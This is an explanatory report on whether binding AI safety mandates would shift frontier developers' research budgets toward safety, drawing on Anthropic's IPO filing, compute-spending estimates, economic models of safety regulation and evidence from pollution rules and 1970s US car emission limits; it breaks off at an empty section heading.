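# Would binding AI safety mandates change what frontier developers spend on research?

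## What a safety mandate could change in a developer's research budget

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They spend billions of dollars a year on research, some of it to make models more capable and some to learn how to test, control and understand them. Outsiders do not know how the money is split between the two.

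A safety mandate legally requires developers to test, protect, explain or document their models, with penalties for those that don't. The European Union and some US states have passed such laws. Supporters often expect mandates to shift money, computing power and hiring toward safety. Sceptics expect a cheaper response, in which developers write the documents, pay outside firms for the tests and leave their research programmes alone.

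The disagreement is about additional spending, meaning safety spending that would not have happened without the mandate. Measuring it requires two things that are hard to get: an agreed line between safety research and work that merely satisfies a law, and a figure for what developers spent before the law took effect.

### Safety research, compliance work and routine testing

Safety research is work to gain new knowledge about how to evaluate, align, interpret or protect AI models. Aligning a model means getting it to behave as its developers intend. Compliance work is anything a developer does to meet a legal duty or prove that it meets one, whether or not it produces new knowledge. Routine testing applies an existing method to one model, and produces a result about that model but little that would help with the next.

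Work counts as research because of what it aims to find out, and as compliance because of why the developer does it. A project can therefore be both, and a routine test that a developer runs voluntarily is neither.

One tester's work before a model release can include both compliance and safety research. Staff may test for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. Running a stored collection of known jailbreaks and recording the failure rate is routine testing, and it also becomes compliance work once a law requires it. If a tester then finds a new kind of attack, works out why it succeeds and tries it on other models, that work is safety research. An accountant who has to enter one number for the tester's fortnight will put both kinds of work under the same heading.

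Work on a new interpretability method can belong to several spending categories at once. Interpretability is the study of the computations inside a model, so a team that devises a better way to read them is seeking new knowledge. Engineers may use the same method to find out why a training run went badly, in which case the money also supported capability work. If a law obliges developers to explain their models, the project is compliance work too. Whether it counts as additional spending depends on whether the team would have had the funds anyway, which no ledger records.

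The monitoring classifier is the hardest item to categorize. It is a smaller model that reads the main model's inputs and outputs and flags problems such as requests for help with malware. It protects the public, but it also keeps fraudsters off the service, reassures business customers and, if it is precise enough, lets the main model refuse fewer harmless requests. A developer could count all of its cost as safety spending, none of it, or only the amount above what a cruder classifier would cost if it did only the commercial job. The last option is right in principle, but nobody can calculate that amount with much confidence. Running the classifier on every conversation also uses computing power, which is a cost of serving customers and may not appear in the research budget.

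A workable convention is to count work as safety research if its product would help someone test or protect a different model, and to ask separately whether the developer would have done it without the law. This settles the cases of the stored jailbreaks and the interpretability method, but only partly settles that of the classifier, which much real safety work resembles. In such cases a developer can relabel existing work as safety research, so that reported spending rises while real spending does not. It can do this without making a false statement, by reading a vague word generously.

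### What a rule can require and what it can move

One kind of mandate, a performance standard, sets a measurable result and leaves the method to the firm. Legislators might, for example, require a model to refuse 99 per cent of a fixed set of requests about biological weapons. If existing methods can meet the standard, the developer can adjust the model without new research. Otherwise, it must find a new method or keep the model off the market, and research may be the cheaper option.

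A process requirement obliges a firm to adopt and follow a procedure, such as a risk-management framework. A developer that already follows one can comply by paying for some legal work, while a developer without one has to build it and may need to hire staff. The procedure's content matters more than its existence, because a commitment to fix whatever problems testing finds can lead to research, while a commitment to hold a review meeting probably will not.

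A disclosure rule requires a developer to publish or report information but does not require any particular result. The direct cost is small. Any effect on research has to come from customers, investors, journalists or regulators who dislike what they read and penalize the developer for it.

Actual laws mix these kinds. The EU AI Act has a class for the most capable models, called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model belongs to it if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Developers can follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code of July 2025, to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Signatories give the EU AI Office a safety and security report, called the Model Report, on each covered model. An independent external evaluator is a tester with no financial, operational or management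 dependence on the developer. Some reformers would go further and require by law that a minimum share of research spending go to safety.

Any mandate can change how a developer allocates money, computing power and staff, and which research questions it pursues. There is no reason to expect all four to change together.

Money is the easiest resource to count and may be the least scarce at the richest developers. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. According to Financial Express, in *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, the company held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A firm with that much could pay for a lot of mandated testing without cutting other spending.

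*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". The company buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. So in the short run, it would have to take chip time for a mandated test from other work or rent it at high short-term prices.

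Staff are also scarce, since the people who can design a good test for dangerous capabilities are often the people who would otherwise be doing safety research. Economists call it crowding out when mandated work takes money or staff from other research, including other safety research. A mandate can also change which questions researchers study, even if the budget, headcount and chips stay the same. For example, if a law makes developers test for chemical and biological misuse, a safety team may drop its work on whether models deceive their overseers. That change wouldn't appear in a developer's accounts, and it may matter more than a change in spending.

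### A worked example

Suppose a developer spends 1,000 units on research, including 50 on safety research, and a new law requires testing and reporting that cost 30. Suppose also that this work is entirely routine, so nobody learns anything general from it. The table shows the developer's spending under four assumptions about where the 30 units come from.

| Source of the 30 | Research budget | Total under the safety heading | Share | Safety research alone | Share | Additional spending |
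|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law yet | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 50 | 5.0% | none |
| New money | 1,030 | 80 | 7.8% | 50 | 4.9% | 30 |
| Cuts to the existing 50 | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 20 | 2.0% | 0 |
| New name for existing work | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% | 50 | 5.0% | 0 |
| Purchase from an outside firm, on the legal department's budget | 1,000 | 50 (80 with the fee) | 5.0% (7.8% with the fee) | 50 | 5.0% | 30 |

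If the 30 is new money, the developer does more on safety than before, though safety research becomes a slightly smaller share of its budget because the total has grown. If the 30 comes out of the existing 50, spending under the safety heading stays the same while safety research falls by three-fifths. A regulator who looked only at the heading would conclude that the law had cost the developer nothing and done no harm.

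In the renaming case, the developer was already spending 30 on release testing but had counted it in the other 950. It reclassifies the 30 as safety spending, which gives the highest share of any row, 8.0 per cent, although nobody at the company has changed what they do.

Buying testing from an outside firm is fully additional spending, but the developer's research budget stays the same and the outside firm gains the testing experience. That could be a benefit, since the firm can apply what it learns from one client to the next, but it could equally mean that the developer's own researchers never work on the problem directly. Outsourcing can also occur alongside the cases in the other rows, because it concerns who does the work, not which activity loses funds. If the developer pays the fee out of the 50, its in-house safety research drops to 20, as in the crowding-out case.

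The developer could also take the 30 out of the 950, from work on making models more capable, which is what most advocates of mandates hope for. The accounts would then show 80 for safety and 920 for everything else, the same figures that renaming produces. An outsider could not tell a real shift of effort from a change of label using the published totals without knowing what the staff and chips were doing before.

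The assumption that the mandated work produces no useful knowledge is a strong one. If 10 of the 30 produces knowledge that others can use, safety research rises to 60 out of 1,030, or 5.8 per cent, in the new-money case, and recovers to 30, or 3.0 per cent, in the case of cuts. When the mandate is funded from the 50, safety research stays at 50 only if all the mandated work is research. That seems unlikely for a duty to test and report, although a legislator might still prefer 30 of well-aimed testing to 30 of research on an unimportant question.

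Growth complicates the comparison further. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates in *The finances of AI* that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. If the developer in the example grew at that rate, its total spending would reach 4,000. Safety spending that had risen from 50 to 80 would then be 2.0 per cent of the total, so its share would have fallen by more than half even though the amount rose. If the developer had kept safety research at 5 per cent without any law, it would be spending 200. An effect of 30 is hard to detect within a rise of 150 that would have happened anyway, and an observer could wrongly credit the law with the whole rise.

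### What outsiders know about the baseline

For a real developer, the equivalent of the 1,000 has started to come into view. The equivalent of the 50 has not.

The best-documented split of research computing comes from Epoch AI. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, start from its earlier estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of that, 9.6 per cent, went into the final training runs of released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. To check whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu looked at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Over roughly a year, MiniMax had spent $141 million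 and Z.ai $216 million.

Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs by dividing the number of operations each model's training needed by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by an hourly rental price of $1.50 to $3.00. Chips run well below their peak speed, so they assumed a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for the main phase of training and less for reinforcement learning. Final runs came to 22.6 per cent of research compute at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because a single video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40 per cent of the training cost, and its own cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

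This work is useful here mostly for showing what the compute data leave out. Most research compute goes to things other than the model the public sees. Safety experiments must be part of that, but the breakdown has no safety category. A legal threshold based on training compute, such as the EU's, therefore identifies a model but doesn't measure how its developer spends the larger part of its research budget.

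The dollar amounts are out of date too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, though that sum covers serving customers as well as research.

Anthropic's prospectus is the most informative document so far. According to Tom's Hardware's analysis, the company's compute costs were $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, and the outlet estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. The remainder, at least $5.93 billion or about two-thirds of the total, went to training, research and internal use of the company's own models. It includes the next model's training run, the safety team's experiments and employees' routine use of Claude. Anthropic treats compute as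 one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

Anthropic's IPO filing reports some other expenses separately. Digiday's *Anthropic's ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026) gives the company's advertising spending as $33 million in 2024 and $147 million in 2025. Tom's Hardware, which covers the research costs in some detail, reports no comparable figure for safety research. The filing is several hundred pages long, so the press may have missed one, but a safety budget from the developer best known for safety would have been news.

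Anthropic's legal form does not require it to spend a particular amount on safety research. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, the company describes itself as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI.

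Even if a developer had a safety budget, it would not include every cost of caution. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. A developer loses time and revenue through such a delay, but these losses are not counted as research spending.

A prospectus may also not be candid about safety spending. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down its willingness to accept real costs for safety. If he is right, a developer has a reason to make its safety spending look small to investors and large to regulators. It could do both without making anything up, because the borders between research, testing and compliance are vague.

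Less information is available for OpenAI, which filed for a listing confidentially and, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, has put it off until next year. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so it has no prospectus of its own.

Outside estimates based on press reports can show the scale of the industry, but they cannot replace accounts for detecting a shift of a few percentage points toward safety. Before the filing, Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's total 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research compute. The filing's revenue and operating loss for that year, as reported by Financial Express, imply operating costs of about $11.1 billion, excluding a $1.5 billion legal settlement. Some of the $1.4 billion gap is probably due to accounting, since the press figure left out items such as depreciation. Even so, the gap is about seven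 times as large as 5 per cent of the research compute estimate.

Developers' research spending is hidden, so some people count publications instead. The most direct attempt is Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026). Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. He used a language model, Gemini Flash 3, to estimate from each title alone the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to estimate how the safety share of its output had changed.

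Safety's share of published research rose at OpenAI and, slightly, at DeepMind, but fell steadily at Anthropic, which surprised Finke, given the company's reputation. He suggests that safety may have kept its share of Anthropic's work while the people behind products such as Claude Code began to publish more. He also warns that a post on a company's front page is not equivalent to an entry in a paper index, that the confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, and that the measure, though accurate, may not reflect what one wants to know.

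Commenters on the forum version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out more problems with its count. It leaves out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which lowers that company's measured safety share. It includes DeepMind's many natural science papers, which have little to do with frontier models and lower its share too. But developers rarely publish research that would improve their best models, so the count misses the largest part of all three companies' research. This probably raises their measured safety shares by more than the other problems lower them. One commenter concluded that no public data could answer the question. That may be too strong for trends within one company, but it seems right for the size of each company's safety share and for comparisons between companies.

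Publication counts have another weakness as a test of mandates. Each risk framework or safety report that a developer posts because a law requires it adds a safety title to its website, so the count would rise even if sceptics are right that mandates produce more documents but no more research.

Finke recommends the AI Safety Index from the non-profit Future of Life Institute as a much better version of his own exercise. The index grades companies on their safety practices, which is useful for ranking them, but a grade does not show what share of its money or chips a company devotes to safety.

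Headcount, a natural alternative, is becoming less informative. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, but that total doesn't show how many work on safety. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* adds that Claude models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code that month. With software agents doing so much of the work, the safety team's share of employees may be a poor measure of its share of research, since a small team with a large allocation of computing power could produce more than a big team without one.

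As far as the public record shows, no frontier developer publishes an audited figure for its spending on safety research. Nobody outside these companies has measured their past spending, so there is no independent baseline for checking claims, including a developer's own, that a law has raised or lowered the share spent on safety. Indirect evidence such as hiring, chip allocations and evaluators' contracts can make such claims more or less plausible, but it cannot replace that baseline. If a law eventually requires developers to report their safety spending, there will be no earlier official figure to compare the first one with, and the developer will have chosen what to count.

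## What economic models and industry data say about compliance costs and research

Developers' financial accounts cannot yet show how a mandate affects their spending, so the available evidence is indirect. Economists have modeled how profit-seeking AI firms respond to a safety rule, and these models show whether a mandate could raise or lower a developer's spending. Economists have also studied how research spending changed in manufacturing industries that had to pay for pollution controls, which gives some idea of how large the effect was there.

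### A weak rule in the wrong place

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a chain of two firms. A developer makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for one use, such as medical screening. A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both. The two firms then bargain over how to split the revenue. Next, the developer chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist either makes it safer or sells it as it is. If either firm declines to take part, both earn nothing.

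In the simplest version safety is a single number, and customers pay more for a safer product. Let g be the safety level at which the developer hands over the model, f the level of the finished product, and s the developer's share of the revenue. The profits are:

Developer: s × r × f − c₀ × g²

Specialist: (1 − s) × r × f − c₁ × (f − g)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the two firms' costs. The squares mean that each further step in safety costs more than the last.

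Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and that the firms split the revenue equally. With no law, the developer does best by handing over the model at a safety level of 0.25, and the specialist by adding 0.25 to whatever level it receives. The finished product therefore reaches 0.50, and each firm earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the specialist alone, slightly below the product's current safety of 0.50. The developer can now do nothing about safety and still count on the specialist, who must bring the product to 0.49 or leave the market. The specialist pays 0.240 for the work and receives 0.245 in revenue, so it stays in business with almost no profit. The developer pays nothing and earns 0.245, more than before, while safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

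The table applies the same formulas to other floors, keeping the equal split.

| Floor | Developer's safety level | Finished product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1.00 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
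| 0.50 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A floor of 0.40 for the specialist cuts safety by a fifth, which is more damage than a floor of 0.49 does. A floor below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer's half of the revenue would then be worth less than its profit from doing its share of the work. A floor of 1.00 doubles safety, but the developer does only enough to stop the specialist from quitting and keeps all the profit.

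With floors for both firms, safety doubles and each firm earns more than it did without a law. A voluntary agreement would not achieve this. If the developer raised its model's safety to 0.50 because the specialist promised to add more, the specialist would still do best by adding its usual 0.25, and the developer's profit would fall to 0.125. The law makes the promise credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some firms openly ask for regulation.

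The example uses convenient numbers, but the backfiring is more general. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some range of floors just below the unregulated safety level backfires whenever both firms get part of the revenue. Letting the firms renegotiate does not prevent this. In their worked case with a floor of 0.49, the split that maximizes joint profit gives the developer about 88 per cent of the revenue, but safety still ends at 0.49 and the specialist breaks even.

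They also solved 49,686 games in which the firms choose performance as well as safety. Safety floors again backfired when set just below the unregulated safety level, with most of the burden on the specialist. When only the specialist faced a floor, the developer put its money into performance and left safety to the specialist. This implies that a mandate on businesses that deploy frontier models could lead the models' developers to shift their own money away from safety.

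### Why businesses pay for safer models

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a similar chain and does not find this backfiring effect. One developer sells access to an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. In Tsoy's basic economic model, the developer bears none of that loss.

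The developer first decides how much to spend on safety. Each business then bargains with it over the access fee, decides how much safety work to add, and finally chooses how much to sell. Safety work here means collecting data and training the model on it, and the cost to a business of each unit it sells is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where k is the amount of safety data the business collects and n is the amount the developer collects. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because the developer's general data fit each business's task less well than its own data do. The term b measures how much accidents cost when there is little safety data, and β how quickly more data reduces that cost. The remaining cost, a, is what even a perfectly trained model would leave.

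A business pays for safety because fewer accidents lower its cost per sale, which lets it take customers from its rivals. Since the rivals do the same, businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's joint profit. The developer also has a reason to invest in safety, since businesses will pay a higher fee for a safer model. But bargaining gives it only part of the gain, so it may spend less than would be best for the industry as a whole.

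The most important result for mandates is that each business has a target for total safety data and tops up whatever the developer provides. Suppose the target is 100 units and the developer's data are worth 30 units to each business, which then adds 70. If an audit forces the developer to provide 50, each business adds only 50 and the product is as safe as before. The audit makes products safer only if it pushes the developer past 100. That could be expensive, because with ρ at 0.5 the developer needs 900 data points to provide 30 units, 2,500 to provide 50 and 10,000 to provide 100.

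The next table shows what each policy does in Tsoy's model while businesses are still doing some of the safety work themselves.

| Policy | Developer's safety spending | Businesses' safety spending | Total safety | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit with a minimum for the developer | up | down | unchanged | lower for the developer; the industry's total can rise |
| Minimum for finished products, above the businesses' target | unchanged | up | up | can rise or fall, and falls if the rule is strict |
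| Higher fines for accidents | unchanged | up | up | down |
| Subsidy for the businesses' safety work | down | up | up | up, at public expense |
| Subsidy for the developer's safety work | up | down | unchanged | up, at public expense |

Fines do not change the developer's spending as long as businesses collect some safety data themselves. The developer can charge businesses for the collection costs its data save them, and that saving does not depend on the size of the fine. A subsidy that makes the businesses' own data cheaper reduces the saving, so the developer does less. Once the developer provides so much data that businesses stop collecting their own, its spending does respond to fines, and an audit that demands more from it makes products safer.

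Tsoy finds that moving part of the existing liability for accidents from the businesses to the developer changes neither side's investment or profit, because the developer recovers the cost through its fee. Adding new liability has opposing effects on investment. It encourages safety work by making accidents more expensive, but discourages it by making the whole business less profitable.

The two models give different results for weak floors largely because the downstream firm behaves differently in each. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the downstream specialist adds a fixed amount of safety regardless of what it receives, so the developer's own effort adds fully to the safety of the finished product unless a floor requires the specialist to fill any gap. In Tsoy's model, businesses make up any shortfall from their safety target without any law, so a floor below that target gives the developer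 no new reason to do less. One could test which description is closer to the truth by checking whether banks and hospitals that deploy AI models do less of their own testing when a developer releases a safer model.

### Where real developers depart from the models

Both models assume that the regulator can measure safety and will punish every breach severely enough to matter. Only a firm's safety level counts in the models, so a firm cannot comply by writing a document, as sceptics of mandates most expect firms to do. The models therefore describe performance standards, and process requirements and disclosure rules need a different analysis.

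In both models, firms buy safety at a known price and do no research that could produce safety methods for later AI systems. When the developer in Tsoy's model invests more, it collects more training data. A real developer could respond to a mandate by collecting more data without doing any safety research, or it could look for a cheaper method and end up spending less.

The models also leave out the harms that frontier mandates are mainly meant to prevent. In both, firms profit from being safer, either because customers pay more or because accidents cost less. That fits a chatbot that gives bad refund advice but not one that helps someone build a weapon, because most of the damage would fall on people who aren't customers. Tsoy says the analysis does not cover catastrophic risks. Developers probably spend less on protection that customers won't pay for, so a mandated minimum would require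 more of them than it does in either model.

Both models also simplify the market by assuming a single developer at the top of the chain. Tsoy sketches a version with several developers and concludes that fees would fall while safety investment stayed the same, provided businesses find it hard to switch. That version leaves out the race to release a model first, which is the pressure that developers themselves complain about. Frontier developers also sell chatbots and coding tools directly to the public, which makes them both developer and specialist. The backfiring effect depends on leaving the work to another firm, so it should be weaker for those products.

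The modelled firms drop out when they would make a loss, whereas Anthropic made an operating loss in 2025 and kept growing on investors' money. Unlike the firms in the models, it also cannot always buy more safety work at a steady price, because it reserves computing capacity far ahead. Tsoy also assumes that AI gives its users only a modest cost advantage.

### Pollution rules and research in manufacturing

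Evidence from other industries avoids some of these problems because it is based on what firms did. Most of it comes from a debate that the Harvard business professor Michael Porter started in 1991, when he argued that strict environmental rules can push firms to innovate. Pollution rules resemble AI safety mandates in one useful way, since both require firms to spend money to prevent harm to others.

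Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation And Innovation*, distinguished three versions of Porter's claim. In the narrow version, rules that set outcomes and leave the method to the firm encourage innovation. In the weak version, firms subject to a rule will do more research of some kind, if only to comply more cheaply, whether or not they benefit overall. In the strong version, a rule can shock firms into finding profitable ideas they had overlooked. The weak version is the relevant one for AI mandates.

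Jaffe and Palmer estimated how company-funded research in 24 US manufacturing industries varied with each industry's pollution control spending in the year before, or over the previous five years. Their data ran from the mid-1970s to 1991. They took pollution control spending from a Census Bureau survey and research spending from a survey for the National Science Foundation, and controlled for the industry's size, government research funding and anything that affected all industries in the same year.

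Industries that spent more on pollution control did less research, because research-heavy industries such as electronics tend to pollute less than steel or timber. But when Jaffe and Palmer followed each industry over time, they found that a 10 per cent rise in pollution control spending was followed shortly afterwards by a rise of about 1.5 per cent in research spending.

The dollar value of a 1.5 per cent increase in research depends on the size of the research budget. If an industry spends $100 million on pollution control and $1 billion on research, the estimate links an extra $10 million of compliance spending to an extra $15 million of research. If it spends $1 billion on pollution control and $100 million on research, an extra $100 million of compliance spending goes with only $1.5 million more research. A frontier developer with a huge research budget and a small compliance budget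 looks more like the first industry, but the data don't show that the same percentage would apply.

The effect of past compliance spending on research differed even among manufacturing industries. Jaffe and Palmer estimated it separately for each industry, using two measures of past spending, a one-year lag and a five-year average. A third of the industries showed a clear positive effect with both measures, and one, fabricated metal products, showed a clear negative effect with both. For one group of chemical firms, the effect was significantly positive with the one-year lag and significantly negative with the five-year average. Jaffe and Palmer took this as a sign that such regressions can establish little about any one industry.

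They found no effect on patents. This could mean that the extra research produced little, or that firms did not patent what it produced. The patent data are also crude, because the patent office sorts inventions by technology, not by the inventor's industry. If General Motors invents a digital controller for fuel injection, the patent probably counts for the electronics industry.

More importantly, pollution control spending does not directly measure how strict the rules are. An industry that responds badly to a rule may spend more than one that responds cleverly, and a rule strict enough to close plants can lower recorded spending. The survey also left out the cost of rules on products, including emission limits on new cars. The research figures cover all of an industry's research, so they cannot show whether firms put off better projects to pay for the new ones.

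Kneller and Manderson (2012), in *Environmental regulations and innovation activity in UK manufacturing industries*, examined that last question. They used a UK government survey that separates environmental research from other research, and covered 25 industries between 2000 and 2006, including a few outside manufacturing such as water supply. They chose the period partly because British policy by then relied in part on taxes and tradable permits that let firms decide how to cut pollution, whereas US rules in earlier decades had often dictated the method.

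Firms innovate to reduce their compliance costs, and successful innovation then changes those costs, so a simple correlation between the two would not show how much costs affect innovation. Kneller and Manderson therefore used each industry's past costs and past innovation to predict the current values, assuming that the past values were unrelated to this year's unexpected changes.

Kneller and Manderson found that higher compliance costs increased environmental research and investment in cleaner equipment, but not total research or total investment. They conclude that environmental projects may have crowded out other, possibly more productive ones. The AI equivalent would be a mandate that raises safety spending without changing the total research budget, which is what most advocates want as long as the money comes from capability work.

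This evidence for crowding out is weaker than it sounds. The average industry in the sample spent about £4 million a year on environmental research and about £500 million on research of all kinds. Even if a rule had doubled environmental research with no cuts elsewhere, the total would have risen by less than 1 per cent. A rise that small would be very hard to detect with seven years of data and large differences between industries. The finding that total research did not measurably increase is therefore compatible with either full crowding out or none.

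Other studies have mixed findings on innovation more broadly. In *Environmental regulation and competitiveness*, Rubashkina, Galeotti and Verdolini studied European manufacturing with a method meant to isolate the part of compliance costs that innovation does not cause. Unlike Jaffe and Palmer, they found that stricter regulation increased patents, but they found no effect on productivity. *Impact of environmental regulations on innovation and performance*, a study of British industrial sectors, reports that regulation reduced innovation in the short run but improved economic performance.

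Enforcement may matter less than expected. Kneller and Manderson's review describes a 2003 study by Brunnermeier and Cohen of 146 US industries, in which an extra $1 million of pollution control spending was associated with 0.04 per cent more environmental patents. Measures of monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference. A rule can also discourage the research it is meant to promote. Jaffe and Palmer cite McCain's 1978 argument that firms may hold back better pollution controls if they expect the regulator to respond by tightening the standard. A frontier developer could likewise hold back a new test for dangerous capabilities if publishing it meant that the law would soon require everyone to run it.

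Together, the pollution studies make it fairly likely that a costly mandate increases research on how to comply with it. They are much weaker evidence that total research would grow, and they give almost no basis for predicting by how much.

### When researchers are scarce

Research spending can rise without any increase in research. If nearly everyone who can do a kind of work is already doing it, firms that want more of it have to bid for the same people. Wages go up, and the firms report higher research spending for the same number of researchers.

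Suppose a mandate makes developers want more safety researchers, and competition for them raises pay by 10 per cent. If no new people enter the field, spending rises by 10 per cent and the amount of research does not change. If higher pay attracts 5 per cent more people of equal ability, spending rises by 15.5 per cent, but only about a third of the increase pays for additional work. If instead plenty of qualified people are waiting to be hired, pay barely rises and nearly all the new money pays for additional research. Spending rises in all three cases, so a published total would not show whether research had increased.

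Jaffe and Palmer note that the supply of research resources changes little in the short run, so more research in heavily regulated industries may mean less elsewhere. They could not test for this because they had no data on how the cost of scientists varied between industries. Higher pay for scientists could explain why they found that research spending rose while patents did not, but so could the weakness of the patent data.

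The supply of AI safety staff depends partly on whether one looks at a single developer or the whole industry. A developer can move its own engineers from capability work to safety work within weeks if it is willing to slow its products down, since many of the skills are the same. Hiring from other safety teams adds no one to the industry's total, and a developer that recruits from universities, outside evaluators or regulators may weaken the groups that check its work. Newcomers need time to train, and the experienced researchers who would train them are already busy with the work the mandate requires.

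If software agents can run routine evaluations, a testing mandate could require more computing power and less staff time. That would free researchers for other work but add to the competition for chips. Designing good evaluations still takes expertise, and a mandate is most likely to run into a shortage of that expertise.

To judge how severe the shortage of safety researchers is, an outsider would need to know how many there are and what they are paid, before and after a law takes effect, and where the new hires came from. Total spending on safety salaries would not be enough, even if a developer published it. If pay jumped while the number of researchers hardly changed, most of the extra money would have gone to people already in the field.

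## US car emission limits and carmakers' research, from 1970

In 1970 Congress set limits on car exhaust that no carmaker knew how to meet in mass production, and gave the industry about five years to meet them. Economists call such a law technology-forcing. The limits were a performance standard, measured in grams of each pollutant per mile. Few laws in any industry more closely resemble a strict safety limit on AI models. The evidence on how carmakers responded comes mainly from patents, court papers and testimony to regulators.

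### Research before the limits

In 1951 Arie Haagen-Smit, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, showed that cars were a major cause of Southern California's smog. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a report for the US Department of Transportation, traces what the carmakers did next. In 1955 General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors joined other firms in a committee of their trade association to study the problem. In 1957 its researchers concluded that the most promising device was a catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust system in which a catalyst, usually a metal such as platinum, helps turn pollutants into harmless gases. They warned readers not to expect one soon, because the converters they tested were noisy, hot and bulky, and the lead in petrol ruined the catalyst. They had not looked into removing nitrogen oxides.

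Carmakers thus knew the likely solution 18 years before they put it on ordinary cars. Chemical firms were more interested in it. Eugene Houdry received a patent for a catalytic muffler in 1962, but according to Invention & Technology's *Doing The Impossible*, consumers put little pressure on anyone to clean up exhaust.

A 1963 California law allowed the state to require exhaust controls on new cars within a year of certifying that practical and affordable ones existed. In March 1964 the carmakers told the state that they could fit nothing before the 1967 model year. In June the state certified four devices, three of them converters from teams of outside firms. In August the carmakers announced that they could do it for the 1966 model year after all, with their own devices. They adjusted the fuel mixture and ignition timing, and every company except Chrysler added an air pump. The prospect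 of having to buy from outsiders moved their date forward by a year, but the limit was loose enough for engine tuning to meet it, and no converter went on a car.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four carmakers and their association, charging them with conspiring to eliminate competition in researching, making and installing pollution controls, and in buying other people's patents on them. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported the allegation that the delay in pollution controls went back to 1953, and noted that the federal government had encouraged the companies to work together on the problem. According to Pop History Dig, the companies argued that the supposed conspiracy was joint research meant to speed up the technology.

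The case never went to trial. A grand jury had spent eighteen months on the matter without indicting anyone. After eight months of negotiation, the parties agreed on a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. States, cities and counties objected because a judgment against the companies would have helped them sue for damages. The US District Court for the Central District of California approved the decree in October 1969, in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*. The decree included no admission of liability, since the companies would not have settled otherwise. It barred them from sharing confidential information on emission control technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter, *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). Under the decree,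 the companies paid no fine and did not have to do more research.

No court worked out how much research the agreement had prevented. Twenty-two states and various local governments and individuals brought their own suits, which a federal appeals court dismissed in 1976, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). In an earlier ruling in the same litigation, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the judge noted that the plaintiffs had conceded they were not trying to prove any specific delay.

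The decree came only fourteen months before the Clean Air Act amendments of December 1970, so their effects on research are hard to separate. If the government was right, carmakers were doing less research in the 1960s than competing firms would have done, and some of the later increase in research came from the end of their agreement. If the companies were right, the decree stopped useful cooperation, and the new limits increased research by more than the figures suggest. Frontier developers that pool their safety research could face the same dispute, since sharing methods avoids duplicated work but also removes a reason to look for a better method than a rival's.

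### The limits and their delays

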